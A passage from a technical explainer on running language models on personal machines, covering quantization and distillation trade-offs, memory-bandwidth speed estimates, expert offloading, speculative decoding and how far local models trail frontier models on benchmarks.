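Agents can often recover from errors, so the damage from lower precision may not show in their final scores. Jang and colleagues tested Google's Gemma-4-31B on simulated customer support for a telephone company. Its score barely changed between 16 bits and 4 bits, falling from 66.7 to 65.4, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The test allowed ten failed calls per conversation. When the researchers counted only conversations with at most two failed calls, the gap in scores grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points.

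Nearly all the 4-bit model's mistakes were of the same kinds as the original's, but it made them more often. Qwen3.6 27B, which rarely made this mistake at 16 bits, showed no significant increase. A high error rate at full precision is therefore a useful warning, although another Gemma model with a similar rate got only slightly worse.

Quantization can also change how a coding agent works without changing its score much. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter coding model solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after running some. When quantized to 4 bits with AWQ, it solved none without running code and 25 after running some. The total was almost the same, but every solution now took at least one extra round. None of the four models in the study lost a significant amount of accuracy, but they solved at most 14% of the problems, so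 the test could have missed a moderate loss.

One prompt isn't enough to measure the effects of quantization. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit agents recovered from temporary tool failures. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results across five prompts ranged from the 8-bit agent scoring 35 points higher to the 4-bit agent scoring 50 points higher.

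### Distillation and smaller models

The other way to save memory is to use fewer weights. Distillation can train a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" model. It also helps convert full-attention models into hybrids.

Suppose the text so far is "the lamp", and the teacher gives "flickered" a probability of 0.6, "glowed" 0.3 and "fell" 0.1. The student learns to match all three probabilities. A common measure of the remaining difference is

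KL = Σ p × ln(p/q),

where p is the teacher's probability for each token and q is the student's. If the student gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the difference is 0.088, and it falls to zero when the probabilities match.

A student model that learns only from text written by others gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teachers supply their probabilities for each token. DeepSeek used this method to combine in one model the skills of more than ten teachers, each trained for a subject such as mathematics or coding.

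Distillation can make a very small model strong at a particular skill. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B learned from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scores 85.6% on MATH-500 at 16 bits, but only 17.5% on the programming test LiveCodeBench.

#### Small models lose facts before reasoning

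DeepSeek's comparison of V4-Flash with the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro shows which capabilities a smaller model keeps. DeepSeek pre-trained the two models separately, so the comparison is evidence about size more than about distillation. Both models have "high" and "max" settings, and max allows more reasoning tokens.

| Test | Flash, high | Flash, max | Pro, high | Pro, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
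| SimpleQA-Verified (facts) | 28.9 | 34.1 | 46.2 | 57.9 |
| HMMT 2026 (competition mathematics) | 91.9 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 88.4 | 91.6 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (agent tasks) | 56.6 | 56.9 | 63.3 | 67.9 |

In mathematics and programming, Flash at max scored higher than Pro at high, so extra reasoning made up for the smaller size. It couldn't make up for missing facts on SimpleQA-Verified, where Flash at max scored 34.1 and Pro scored 45.0 with reasoning switched off. DeepSeek attributes this gap to size, because a larger model retains more of its training data. Extra reasoning also did little for Flash on Terminal Bench.

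A user can supply some of the missing facts through documents or web search, but a gap remains on difficult searches. On BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure information online, Flash scored 73.2 at max and Pro scored 83.4. Flash is too large for most personal machines, and a model a tenth of its size probably knows even fewer facts.

### Which steps to try first

1. Subtract the operating system, other programs and the cache from the machine's memory. If only the cache is too large, shorten the context or quantise the cache before touching the weights.
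2. If the developer trained the model for 4 bits, use those weights.
3. Otherwise, use 8 bits if they fit, and then 4 bits from a method with calibration data close to the intended use.
4. If 4 bits don't fit, try a smaller model, preferably one distilled for the task.
5. Go down to 3 or 2 bits only if the smaller model isn't good enough, and choose a codebook or mixed-precision file.

Alimaskina and colleagues' results support putting step 4 before step 5. A 32B model at 2 bits takes 8 GB, the same as an 8B model at 8 bits. The 2-bit 32B model scored 65.0 on MATH-500, while the 8B model scored 92.4 at 16 bits. They didn't test the 8B model at 8 bits, but its score would have to drop by more than 27 points to fall below the 32B model's. The case for this order is weaker at 3 bits, where Lian and colleagues' 30B model kept its reasoning score.

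V4-Flash on a 128 GB laptop presents the same choice. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* describes an 80.8 GB file that stores most of the model's expert weights at about 2 bits and the more sensitive parts at 8 bits. The full-precision V4-Flash scores 47 on Artificial Analysis's broad index of benchmarks, and Qwen3.6 27B scores 46. The article estimates that compression lowers the score of a model like Qwen by 1 to 3 points at 4 bits, and that of V4-Flash by slightly more in the mixed file, but it gives no measurement for either. The 15 GB Qwen file is therefore the safer first choice, unless the user needs the wider knowledge that a larger model is likely to have.

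### Signs of too much compression

Repetition is the clearest warning that compression has damaged a model. *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) describes using local Qwen models in a small software business. The worst problems were infinite loops and invented information, which appeared most when the model had been compressed to fit on a consumer GPU. This is one user's experience, but controlled tests show the same pattern of loops. At 2 bits, Qwen3-8B finished its reasoning on only 27% of GSM8K questions. Across the tests where Alimaskina and colleagues found unstable reasoning, the average length rose from about 1,800 to 12,200 tokens, and the 2-bit models took longer to answer than the 16-bit ones.

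A compressed model may also reach the right answer and then abandon it. Lotfi and colleagues examined the errors that the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model made on MATH-500. The model had first reached the right answer in 19 of its 72 errors at 16 bits, and in 139 of 265 at 3 bits with AWQ. Compression had changed the model's predictions most where it was already uncertain, often at words such as "wait" and "but".

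Other signs are wrong tool names, answers that stop at the token limit, and a sharp drop in quality on hard questions but not on easy ones. Users can check for these by running the same 20 or 30 real tasks on the compressed model and on an 8-bit or hosted version, with more than one wording of each prompt. They can then compare answer length and the number of failed tool calls as well as the final results.

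Changing how the software picks tokens can help. Lotfi and colleagues lowered the scores a model gives to 50 hesitation words, which shortened reasoning by 12% to 23% on average and usually preserved accuracy. A general penalty on repeated tokens is riskier. In Sukthanker and colleagues' test, it raised a 2-bit Qwen3-30B's score on hard mathematics problems from 40.5 to 63.4, but in Lian and colleagues' test, it often reduced the accuracy of 4-bit and 3-bit versions of Qwen3-4B.

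Alimaskina and colleagues raised the MATH-500 score of a 2-bit Qwen3-8B from 17.2 to 74.2 by detecting when the model was stuck in a loop. The software then returned the model's answer if it had already given one, and otherwise reran the question at 16 bits. This can save time on a server, but the reruns need enough memory for the 16-bit model, which a local machine may not have.

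## Estimating how fast a model runs on a given machine

A model that fits in memory can still be too slow to use. For a single user, decode speed depends mainly on how quickly the machine can move weights from memory to the processor, because it reads every active weight again for each token:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token. At 4 bits each, they take up 6.5 GB, which the machine has to read from memory for every token. A machine with a bandwidth of 250 GB per second can therefore generate at most 250 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 38 tokens per second, provided the whole model fits in its memory. Qwen3.6 27B is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. The same machine has to read 13.5 GB per token to run it, so the limit is 18.5 tokens per second. V4-Flash needs about ten times as much memory but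 can run about twice as fast.

TWiT.tv's *Why Your Laptop Runs AI So Slowly* (2026) checked the formula on two Macs, using a 7.2 GB download of the dense model Qwen3.5 9B and a one-line question.

| Machine | Bandwidth | Calculated limit | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Air, M2 | 100 GB/s | 14 tokens/s | 12.7 tokens/s |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | 614 GB/s | 85 tokens/s | 82.5 tokens/s |

### Why measured speeds fall below the limit

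Besides reading weights, the processor has to start each layer's calculations, pass results between layers and pick the next token. These steps add a delay that matters most when there are few weights to read. On the M2 Air, reading 7.2 GB takes 72 milliseconds, and the measured time per token was 79. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 5.1 billion active parameters, about 2.8 GB at the file's average precision. An NVIDIA DGX Spark could read that in about 10 milliseconds, for a limit of 96 tokens per second. NVIDIA measured 55 tokens per second, or 18 milliseconds per token. The extra 8 milliseconds is close to the Air's 7, but it nearly doubles the time per token.

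The estimate for a mixture of experts can also be too optimistic because developers often keep attention weights at higher precision than the experts when they compress the file. The machine reads all the attention weights for every token but only some of the experts, so the average number of bits per weight understates how much it reads per token.

The KV cache adds to the bytes read for each token as the context grows. Llama-3.1-8B's 4-bit weights take 4.5 GB, which limits decoding to 56 tokens per second at a memory bandwidth of 250 GB per second. At about 34,000 tokens of context, its 16-bit cache is as large as the weights, and the limit falls to 28 tokens per second. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that decode slows by 30% to 50% past about 10,000 tokens on recent high-end MacBooks. Efficient attention can reduce this slowdown, but it can't raise the limit that the weights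 set at short contexts.

Software also affects speed. In *Measured inference benchmarks on a single DGX Spark*, an owner ran the same model at 59 tokens per second in the program Ollama and 75 in vLLM. Both runs used 4-bit weights, though in different formats. Microsoft's *Qwen3.8-27B on a Lenovo laptop* (2026) reports that an update to vLLM's scheduling increased decode steps per second by 14%.

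### Prefill and the wait before an answer

Prefill needs a separate formula because arithmetic usually limits it. Leaving out attention, the formula is

maximum prompt tokens per second = operations per second ÷ (2 × active parameters)

A 27-billion-parameter dense model needs 54 billion operations per token, so a processor that sustains 50 trillion operations per second can process at most about 930 prompt tokens per second. Memory bandwidth doesn't affect this limit, so a machine can be fast at processing prompts and slow at generating answers, or the reverse. The DGX Spark has less than half the M5 Max's bandwidth but a lot of arithmetic power. In NVIDIA's tests of Llama 3.1 8B with 2,048-token prompts, it processed prompts at 10,257 tokens per second and generated answers at 39.

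Suppose machine A processes 500 prompt tokens per second and generates 80 output tokens per second, while machine B processes 2,000 and generates 35. For a 100-token question and a 500-token answer, A finishes in about 6 seconds and B in about 14. If the prompt also includes a 30,000-token document, A takes about 66 seconds and B about 29.

Coding agents run into this problem before they do any work, because the program that connects the model to the user's files, often called a harness, starts every session with long instructions and tool descriptions. In *Nine coding harnesses vs. your laptop*, nasutton timed a 3-bit Qwen3.8 27B on a MacBook Pro with an M4 chip and 24 GB of memory. The laptop processed about 90 prompt tokens per second and generated about 10.

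| Harness | First prompt (tokens) | Wait for first token | Typical later wait | Slowest tenth of later waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 2,008 | 22 s | 1.3 s | 22 s or more |
| codex | 7,804 | 88 s | 9.6 s | 28 s or more |
| goose | 9,617 | 110 s | 1.0 s | 22 s or more |
| opencode | 18,046 | 226 s | 4.6 s | 44 s or more |

Later waits are shorter because the KV cache already holds most of the prompt. Opencode still averaged only 5.7 tokens per second over whole tasks, including the time spent on prefill and running tools. Its opening prompt also took up more than half of the 32,768-token context. Some harnesses also send side requests, such as one to title the session, and on a laptop these compete with the main task. nasutton develops a rival harness, but these timings come from the model server's records.

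Reducing the computation in attention would probably do little to shorten that first wait. Even in GLM-4.7, which has full attention in every layer, attention needs less arithmetic than the rest of the model until a prompt reaches about 28,000 tokens. At 18,000 tokens, a shorter opening prompt or fewer active parameters would help more. Reusing earlier work can help even more. In *colibrì*, JustVugg describes an agent whose side requests made the software reprocess the conversation. Saving the model's state before those requests cut the second turn's time from 86 seconds to 4.9.

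### Comparing current machines

The table uses the 15 GB file of Qwen3.6 27B to turn each maker's bandwidth figure into a limit on decode speed.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Limit for Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 119 tokens/s |
| Apple Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | up to 256 GB | 1,200 GB/s | 80 tokens/s |
| Apple MacBook Pro, M5 Max | up to 128 GB | 614 GB/s | 41 tokens/s |
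| NVIDIA DGX Spark | 64 or 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 18 tokens/s |
| AMD Ryzen AI Halo | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | 17 tokens/s |

The RTX 5090 is the fastest for models that fit in 32 GB, but Tom's Hardware found in *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* that software can slow it severely. The M5 Ultra comes closest to combining speed with memory capacity, and Tom's Hardware expects a 512 GB version later, according to its *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review*.

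RTX Spark laptops, which went on sale in October 2026, have up to 128 GB of memory. Their chip shares its architecture with the DGX Spark's, according to *RTX Spark (N1X) im Test* (Timm), so the DGX Spark's limit is a reasonable first guess for them. *Qwen3-Coder 30B on a Surface Laptop Ultra* (Wiggers, 2026) reports 90.9 tokens per second on one of these laptops. The test used short replies, and the model has only about 3 billion active parameters, so a dense model of similar total size would be far slower.

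Independent results for dense models are lower. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports StorageReview tests in which the fastest machine for one user, a Corsair desktop, reached 19.8 tokens per second. An ASUS desktop with the RTX Spark chip produced a total of 40.0 tokens per second when handling eight requests at once, or 5 per request. Sleeping Robots' *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri* gives results for the Ryzen AI Max+ 395, the chip in the Ryzen AI Halo. The chip generated 33.5 tokens per second with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 3 billion active parameters, and 5.4 with the dense Qwen3.5-27B.

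*Mac Studio M5 Ultra vs M3 Ultra* (Lawton, 2026) reports that the M5 Ultra runs a model with 125 billion parameters at 114 tokens per second. At that speed the machine can read only about 10.5 GB per token, a sixth of what 125 billion weights take up at 4 bits. The model must therefore be using a small share of its weights for each token, so the result is little help in estimating the speed of dense models.

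The only phone speed cited here comes from a developer, Edge0 (2026), which reports that its 35-billion-parameter model generates more than 37 tokens per second on an iPhone 18 Pro Max and uses about 2.5 GB of memory. The weights would take 17.5 GB at 4 bits each, so the phone probably keeps most of them in storage.

### Keeping experts in ordinary memory

On a desktop with a gaming GPU, software can keep the weights that every token needs in the GPU's memory and most of the experts in the computer's ordinary memory, which is larger but slower. The time per token is then roughly the time spent reading weights from the GPU's memory plus the time spent reading them from ordinary memory.

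Suppose a model reads 6.5 GB per token, 2 GB from the memory on an RTX 5090 and 4.5 GB from system memory at 90 GB per second. The first read takes 1 millisecond and the second takes 50, which allows about 20 tokens per second. If the software also keeps the most frequently used experts on the card, and they account for half of the expert reads, the limit rises to about 36 tokens per second, with nearly all the time still spent reading from the slower system memory.

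*NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* (2025) shows how much generation can slow when a model doesn't fit in GPU memory. An RTX 4080, whose memory holds only about a fifth of gpt-oss-120b, generated 12 tokens per second, compared with 41 for a DGX Spark that held all of it. The gap in prefill was much smaller, with 969 tokens per second on the RTX 4080 and 1,159 on the DGX Spark.

The method can work very well when the card holds a large share of the model. JustVugg lists a test of a 68 GB file of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a desktop with a 24 GB card and 62 GB of ordinary memory. The model ran at 51 tokens per second, compared with 9 on the main processor alone.

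### Reading experts from disk

A solid-state drive is much slower than either kind of memory. If Kimi K3 read all 104 billion active parameters at 4 bits from a 10 GB/s drive, each token would require reading 52 GB and take about five seconds. A 500-token answer would take more than 40 minutes.

Every token uses some of the same weights, so good software keeps those in memory and reads only experts from the drive. For example, GLM-5.3 has 744 billion parameters. According to *GLM-5.3 for colibrì (int4-gs64)*, it has 75 layers with experts, uses eight experts per layer for each token, and stores each expert in 21.2 MB. A token therefore needs 75 × 8 × 21.2 MB = 12.7 GB of experts. A 3 GB/s drive would take 4.2 seconds to read them, or less if some are already in memory.

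#### Colibrì

Colibrì is a free program built around this method. It keeps the shared weights in memory and reads experts from disk as the model selects them. It also records which experts the model selects most often for a user's work and keeps those in memory, so it can get faster with use. The table separates results listed by the project from outside tests.

| Machine | Model | Tokens per second | Reported by |
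|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, 25 GB | GLM-5.2, 744B | 0.05–0.1 | the project |
| Ryzen AI Max+ 395, 128 GB | GLM-5.2, 744B | 1.83 | the project |
| Ryzen AI Max+ 395, 128 GB | GLM-5.2, 744B | 0.28–0.42 | Sleeping Robots |
| Six RTX 5090s, all experts on the cards | GLM-5.2, 744B | 9.0–9.2 | the project |
| Machine reading experts at 6.3 GB/s | Kimi K3, 2.8T | about 0.11 | the project |
| Laptop, 61 GB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash cut to 150B | 1.11 | Stevens |

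On the same AMD chip, the project's figure of 1.83 is more than four times the best outside result, from Sleeping Robots. The project measured a machine that had already warmed up. Sleeping Robots used a fairly slow 3 GB/s drive, generated only 24 tokens per run and gave the program little time to learn which experts to keep. Its result is closer to what a new user would see at first, but it depended on skipping experts that the model had given low weight. Without skipping, the speed was about 0.3.

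A faster disk doesn't always help much. In *A 150B MoE on a Developer Laptop*, Stevens (2026) found that the drive accounted for less than 11 seconds of a three-minute run. An infinitely fast drive would have raised the speed only from 1.11 to about 1.18 tokens per second. The laptop had no GPU that Colibrì could use, so calculation took most of the time. Sleeping Robots' machine spent 40% of its time waiting for the disk, probably because its memory could hold less than a quarter of GLM-5.2's 384 GB. Stevens's laptop could hold most of its 85 GB model. That model had about half its experts removed, and the test didn't measure the effect on quality.

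Long prompts are also a problem because different tokens select different experts, so prefill needs most of the model. On a desktop with a 24 GB card and two drives, JustVugg lists about 20 prompt tokens per second for a 2-bit DeepSeek-V4-Flash. At that rate, opencode's opening prompt would take 15 minutes to process. Disk offloading therefore suits jobs that can run overnight, such as summarising a set of documents, but it doesn't make a frontier-sized model practical for conversation.

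#### Edge0-145B

Edge0-145B, released in November 2026, is a mixture of experts that its developer designed for laptops. About 10 billion of its 145 billion parameters are active for each token. Each group of 64 experts shares two large matrices, and each expert adds a small set of its own weights. This sharing reduces how much data the machine has to store and move. The software keeps frequently used experts in GPU memory, a 40 GB library of experts in system memory, and 48 GB of vocabulary data on disk.

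Edge0 reports decoding more than 80 tokens per second on a MacBook Pro, with prefill above 1,100 tokens per second and peak memory use of 29 GB. The decode speed is plausible on the fastest MacBook Pro. Ten billion weights at 4 bits take 5 GB, which limits an M5 Max to 123 tokens per second. With a memory bandwidth of 273 GB per second, the limit would be 55, and reaching 80 would require speculative decoding, which Edge0 uses.

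These are the company's figures, and KIberblick's *Edge0-145B* (2026) points out that Edge0 doesn't give the configuration of the laptop it tested. A MacBook has a single pool of memory, and a 40 GB library doesn't fit within the reported 29 GB memory peak. The peak may leave out files that the operating system holds in memory, so a 32 GB laptop may not be enough. Edge0's example is a laptop with 48 GB.

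### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding produces several tokens from one reading of the weights. It works in three steps:

1. A small draft model, or an extra part of the main model, guesses the next few tokens.
2. The main model checks all the guesses in parallel, as it would check a short prompt.
3. The software keeps the guesses up to the first one that fails, adds one token from the main model and repeats.

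With the correct acceptance rule, speculative decoding samples text from the same probabilities as ordinary decoding, so quality doesn't fall. Suppose the draft model makes three guesses, and each has an 80% chance of being accepted if the ones before it were. The average number of tokens per pass is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ = 2.95. If drafting and checking make each pass 20% longer, decoding is about 2.5 times as fast. If the chance of acceptance is 30%, decoding is only about 18% faster. Predictable text such as code therefore benefits more than text with many possible continuations.

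A single user can benefit well from this method because the processor has spare computing capacity while weights load. Dense models gain most, since checking four tokens requires reading the same weights as generating one. Sleeping Robots lists 22.9 tokens per second for the dense Gemma 4 31B with this method. A common 4-bit file of that model takes 17 GB, which would limit ordinary decoding on the same machine to about 15 tokens per second.

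In a mixture of experts, each token guessed by speculative decoding may need different experts, so checking several tokens means reading more weights. JustVugg reports gains of about 15% to 20% for two Qwen models of this kind. When the experts are on disk, speculative decoding can slow the model down. In Sleeping Robots' test of GLM-5.2, each pass produced 2.67 tokens on average, but reading the extra experts took more time than the guesses saved. Turning speculative decoding off raised the best speed from 0.29 to 0.42 tokens per second.

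## Measuring how far local models trail the frontier

A model can fit in memory and run fast enough but still be much less capable than the best remote models. One way to express the difference is as a capability lag, the time between the frontier reaching a score and another class of models reaching it. Anyone can estimate a lag from published scores:

1. Choose a test that resembles the intended work.
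2. Find the local model's score in the form in which it will run.
3. Find the first publicly available model that scored at least as high on the same version of the test.
4. Count the time from that model's release to the local model's release, or to the present day.

Epoch AI's August 2025 data provide an example. EXAONE 4.0 32B, a Korean model small enough for one gaming GPU, came out on July 15, 2025, and scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The first frontier model to do as well was OpenAI's o1, which scored 75% and came out on December 5, 2024. The lag was 222 days, or just over seven months.

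Step 2 is easy to skip because published scores usually come from a full-precision model on a server, often at its highest reasoning setting. Compression lowers the score a little, and less reasoning can lower it a lot. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, reports on its page *Qwen3.8 27B* that this model scores 20 points on the company's Intelligence Index at the highest reasoning setting, 16 at the low setting and 10 with reasoning off. At the highest setting, the model writes about 110,000 tokens per task. That would take more than an hour and a half on an NVIDIA DGX Spark, which can generate at most about 18 tokens per second with a model of this size. A user who turns reasoning down to save time has a weaker model than the published comparison suggests.

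The best open-weight models are much too large for personal machines, so their lag behind the frontier doesn't measure how far local models trail it. The estimates below are separate for open-weight models of any size, models that fit on one gaming GPU, and models that fit in 128 GB of memory.

### Open-weight models of any size

Most estimates put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the frontier. The main estimates come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Epoch AI, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

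| Estimate | Subject | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall, best American model | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Overall | Best available each day | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | Several | About 7 months |
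| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure the lag at different times. Once an open-weight model is out, its lag grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. Epoch AI's figure averages over every day in a five-month period, so it includes the lag that builds up between releases.

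The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding that two models match. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on April 20, 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on November 18, 2025, so by a simple comparison Kimi was at least five months behind. But Kimi's score has an uncertainty interval of 148.4 to 159.3. Epoch AI resamples the benchmark results many times and counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, which favours the open-weight model. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score instead, the average lag rose from four months to six.

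The longer figure fits better with the gap in points. Open-weight models trailed by an average of eight ECI points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, the frontier rises eight points in about seven months.

Raschka used a different index, the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis. Both indexes estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty for each test, using a method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes for the ECI. In a simple version, a model of capability C should score

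1/(1 + e^−(C − D))

on a test of difficulty D. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%, and if C is one unit higher, it is 73%. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, but the result still depends on which tests each index includes. Kimi K3.1 Pro only drew level with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index. On the Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of scores, it was two points ahead of Fable 5.1, as Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported.

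The longer lags in cybersecurity probably reflect a real difference between subjects. AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow tasks. On longer, multi-step exercises, it performed like Opus 4.5, from November 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

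It isn't clear whether the overall gap is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that open-weight models take about half as long to catch up in each new period of AI development as in the one before. An updated DeepSeek-R1 took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, o1-preview, while Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Opus 4.5. But these figures measure the time taken to catch the model that opened each period, and better frontier models had been released by then. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months from January 2023 to October 2025, slightly shorter than its figure for 2026. AISI's range for the lag in cybersecurity did narrow, from 6–10 months for earlier open-weight models.

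### Models that fit one gaming GPU

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single gaming GPU trailed the frontier by 6 to 12 months. It drew one trend line through the best small models and another through the best models of any size, then measured the average time gap between them.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
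| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (votes by users) | 12.4 months |

LM Arena shows people two answers and asks which they prefer. The longer lag there suggests that small models did better on tests than in people's judgement, although people can also vote for an answer because of its style.

Epoch AI calculated that an NVIDIA RTX 5090 could hold a model with up to 40 billion parameters, assuming 4-bit weights, 2 GiB for other software and a 6.6 GiB cache for a context of only 8,000 tokens. At 20,000 tokens, a common length for a reasoning model's output, the cache would take 15 GiB, and the largest model that fits would have about 25 billion parameters. A hybrid model with a smaller cache leaves more memory for parameters, so efficient attention can affect which model a gaming GPU can run.

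#### Bringing the estimate up to date

Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B is a good model for updating this baseline. In August, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that it had tied with GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. The frontier had reached that level by April 23, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) scored at 55 in June on nearly the same scale.

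The frontier probably hadn't reached 52 by December 2025, though. GPT-5.2, released that month, led the previous version of the index with 50 points, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Models score lower on the newer version. GPT-5.5 fell from 60 to 55, DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 52 to 44 and Kimi K2.6 from 54 to 43, according to the June figures and Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). So GPT-5.2 would almost certainly score below 52 on the newer version.

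Qwen3.8 27B was thus about four to eight months behind when Alibaba released it. By early December it was seven to twelve months behind, and no model of its size had clearly overtaken it. Artificial Analysis' ranking of small open-weight models, *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, listed Qwen4 35B-A3B and Inkling 2 Mini as tied for first with 300 points on the Progress Index. In November, its *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* had given Qwen3.8 27B a score of 303.

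These differences are too small to mean much, because Artificial Analysis keeps re-estimating the scores. The score of another model, Nanbeige4.3-33B, fell from 306 to 299 between the two rankings. But all the small models are well below Ergo's 323, a level the frontier reached in June. This independently puts the best of them at least six months behind the frontier.

Newer small models have improved more in speed than in score. Qwen4 35B-A3B scores about the same as Qwen3.8 27B but uses a ninth as many parameters per token.

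#### A longer estimate from another index

The ECI suggests a longer lag for an earlier model of this size. Epoch AI gives a score of 145.2 to Qwen3.6 Flash, which Alibaba Cloud confirms is its name for the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from April 2026. OpenAI's o3, from a year earlier, scored 147.1. On the Intelligence Index, however, the same Qwen model scored one point above GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, and GPT-5 was then only eight months old.

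The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the interval around the Qwen model's ECI, 142.5 to 152.1, includes GPT-5's score of 150. But a claim such as "eight months behind" is more precise than the data support. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 6 to 12 months still looks about right for models that run on one gaming GPU.

### Models that fit in 128 GB

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight model that could run on the most expensive MacBook Pro. The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB from May 2024 to May 2026. To qualify, a model had to generate at least five tokens per second at a usable level of compression. The models' scores are from version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index.

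| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47 |

The score for March 2025 should be at least 16, since Qwen2.5 72B was still available. The improvement is large even with that correction. The article attributes it to mixture-of-experts models, more aggressive quantisation and better training of small reasoning models. Laptop memory bandwidth rose by about half, which made generation faster but didn't change which models would fit in memory.

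*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* summarises the rise from 10 to 47 as a doubling every 10.7 months, more than twice as fast as Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The arithmetic is right, but an index score, unlike a transistor count, depends on which tests the index includes and how hard they are, so twice the score doesn't mean twice the capability.

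The ratio between two models' scores can change when the tests change. On the version of the Intelligence Index in use in August 2025, Gemma 3 27B scored 25 and gpt-oss-20b scored 49, a ratio of about 2. On version 4.0, they scored 10 and 24, a ratio of 2.4. Ratios are especially misleading when scores are near zero. In Epoch AI's data, the best small model's score rose from 2 points in September 2023 to 20 in June 2024, which would mean doubling about every 2.7 months.

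An index also has a maximum score. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* extends its trend to about 75 by May 2027, but another year at that doubling rate would actually give 102, which is above the maximum of 100. In practice, Artificial Analysis replaces tests as they become too easy, so the same model can score differently on different versions of the index. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 in August 2026 but scores 20 on version 5.0.2.

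The ECI doesn't have a natural zero either. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If it had chosen 30 and 50, every lag would be the same, but GPT-5 would appear 67% better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of 15%.

The laptop series is therefore better read as a lag. Gemini 3 Pro scored 48 in November 2025 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 47 in April 2026, so the laptop was at least five months behind. The true lag is probably a little longer, because the laptop could run only a heavily compressed version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

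The extra memory added little to the score at that point, since Qwen3.6 27B, which fits on a gaming GPU, scored 46. More recent scores are hard to compare with the 2026 results above because they use a different scale. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)* ranks NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL first among models of 40 to 150 billion parameters. In October 2026 it scored 26 on version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, compared with 12 for gpt-oss-120b, according to Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich mittelgroßer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (40B-150B)*. That is clear progress on gpt-oss-120b, which led the laptop series a year earlier. A 128 GB machine can run every model that fits on a gaming GPU, so its lag can't be longer than a gaming GPU's, but how much shorter it is now remains uncertain.

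### Why the gap may be longer in practice

#### Training for the test

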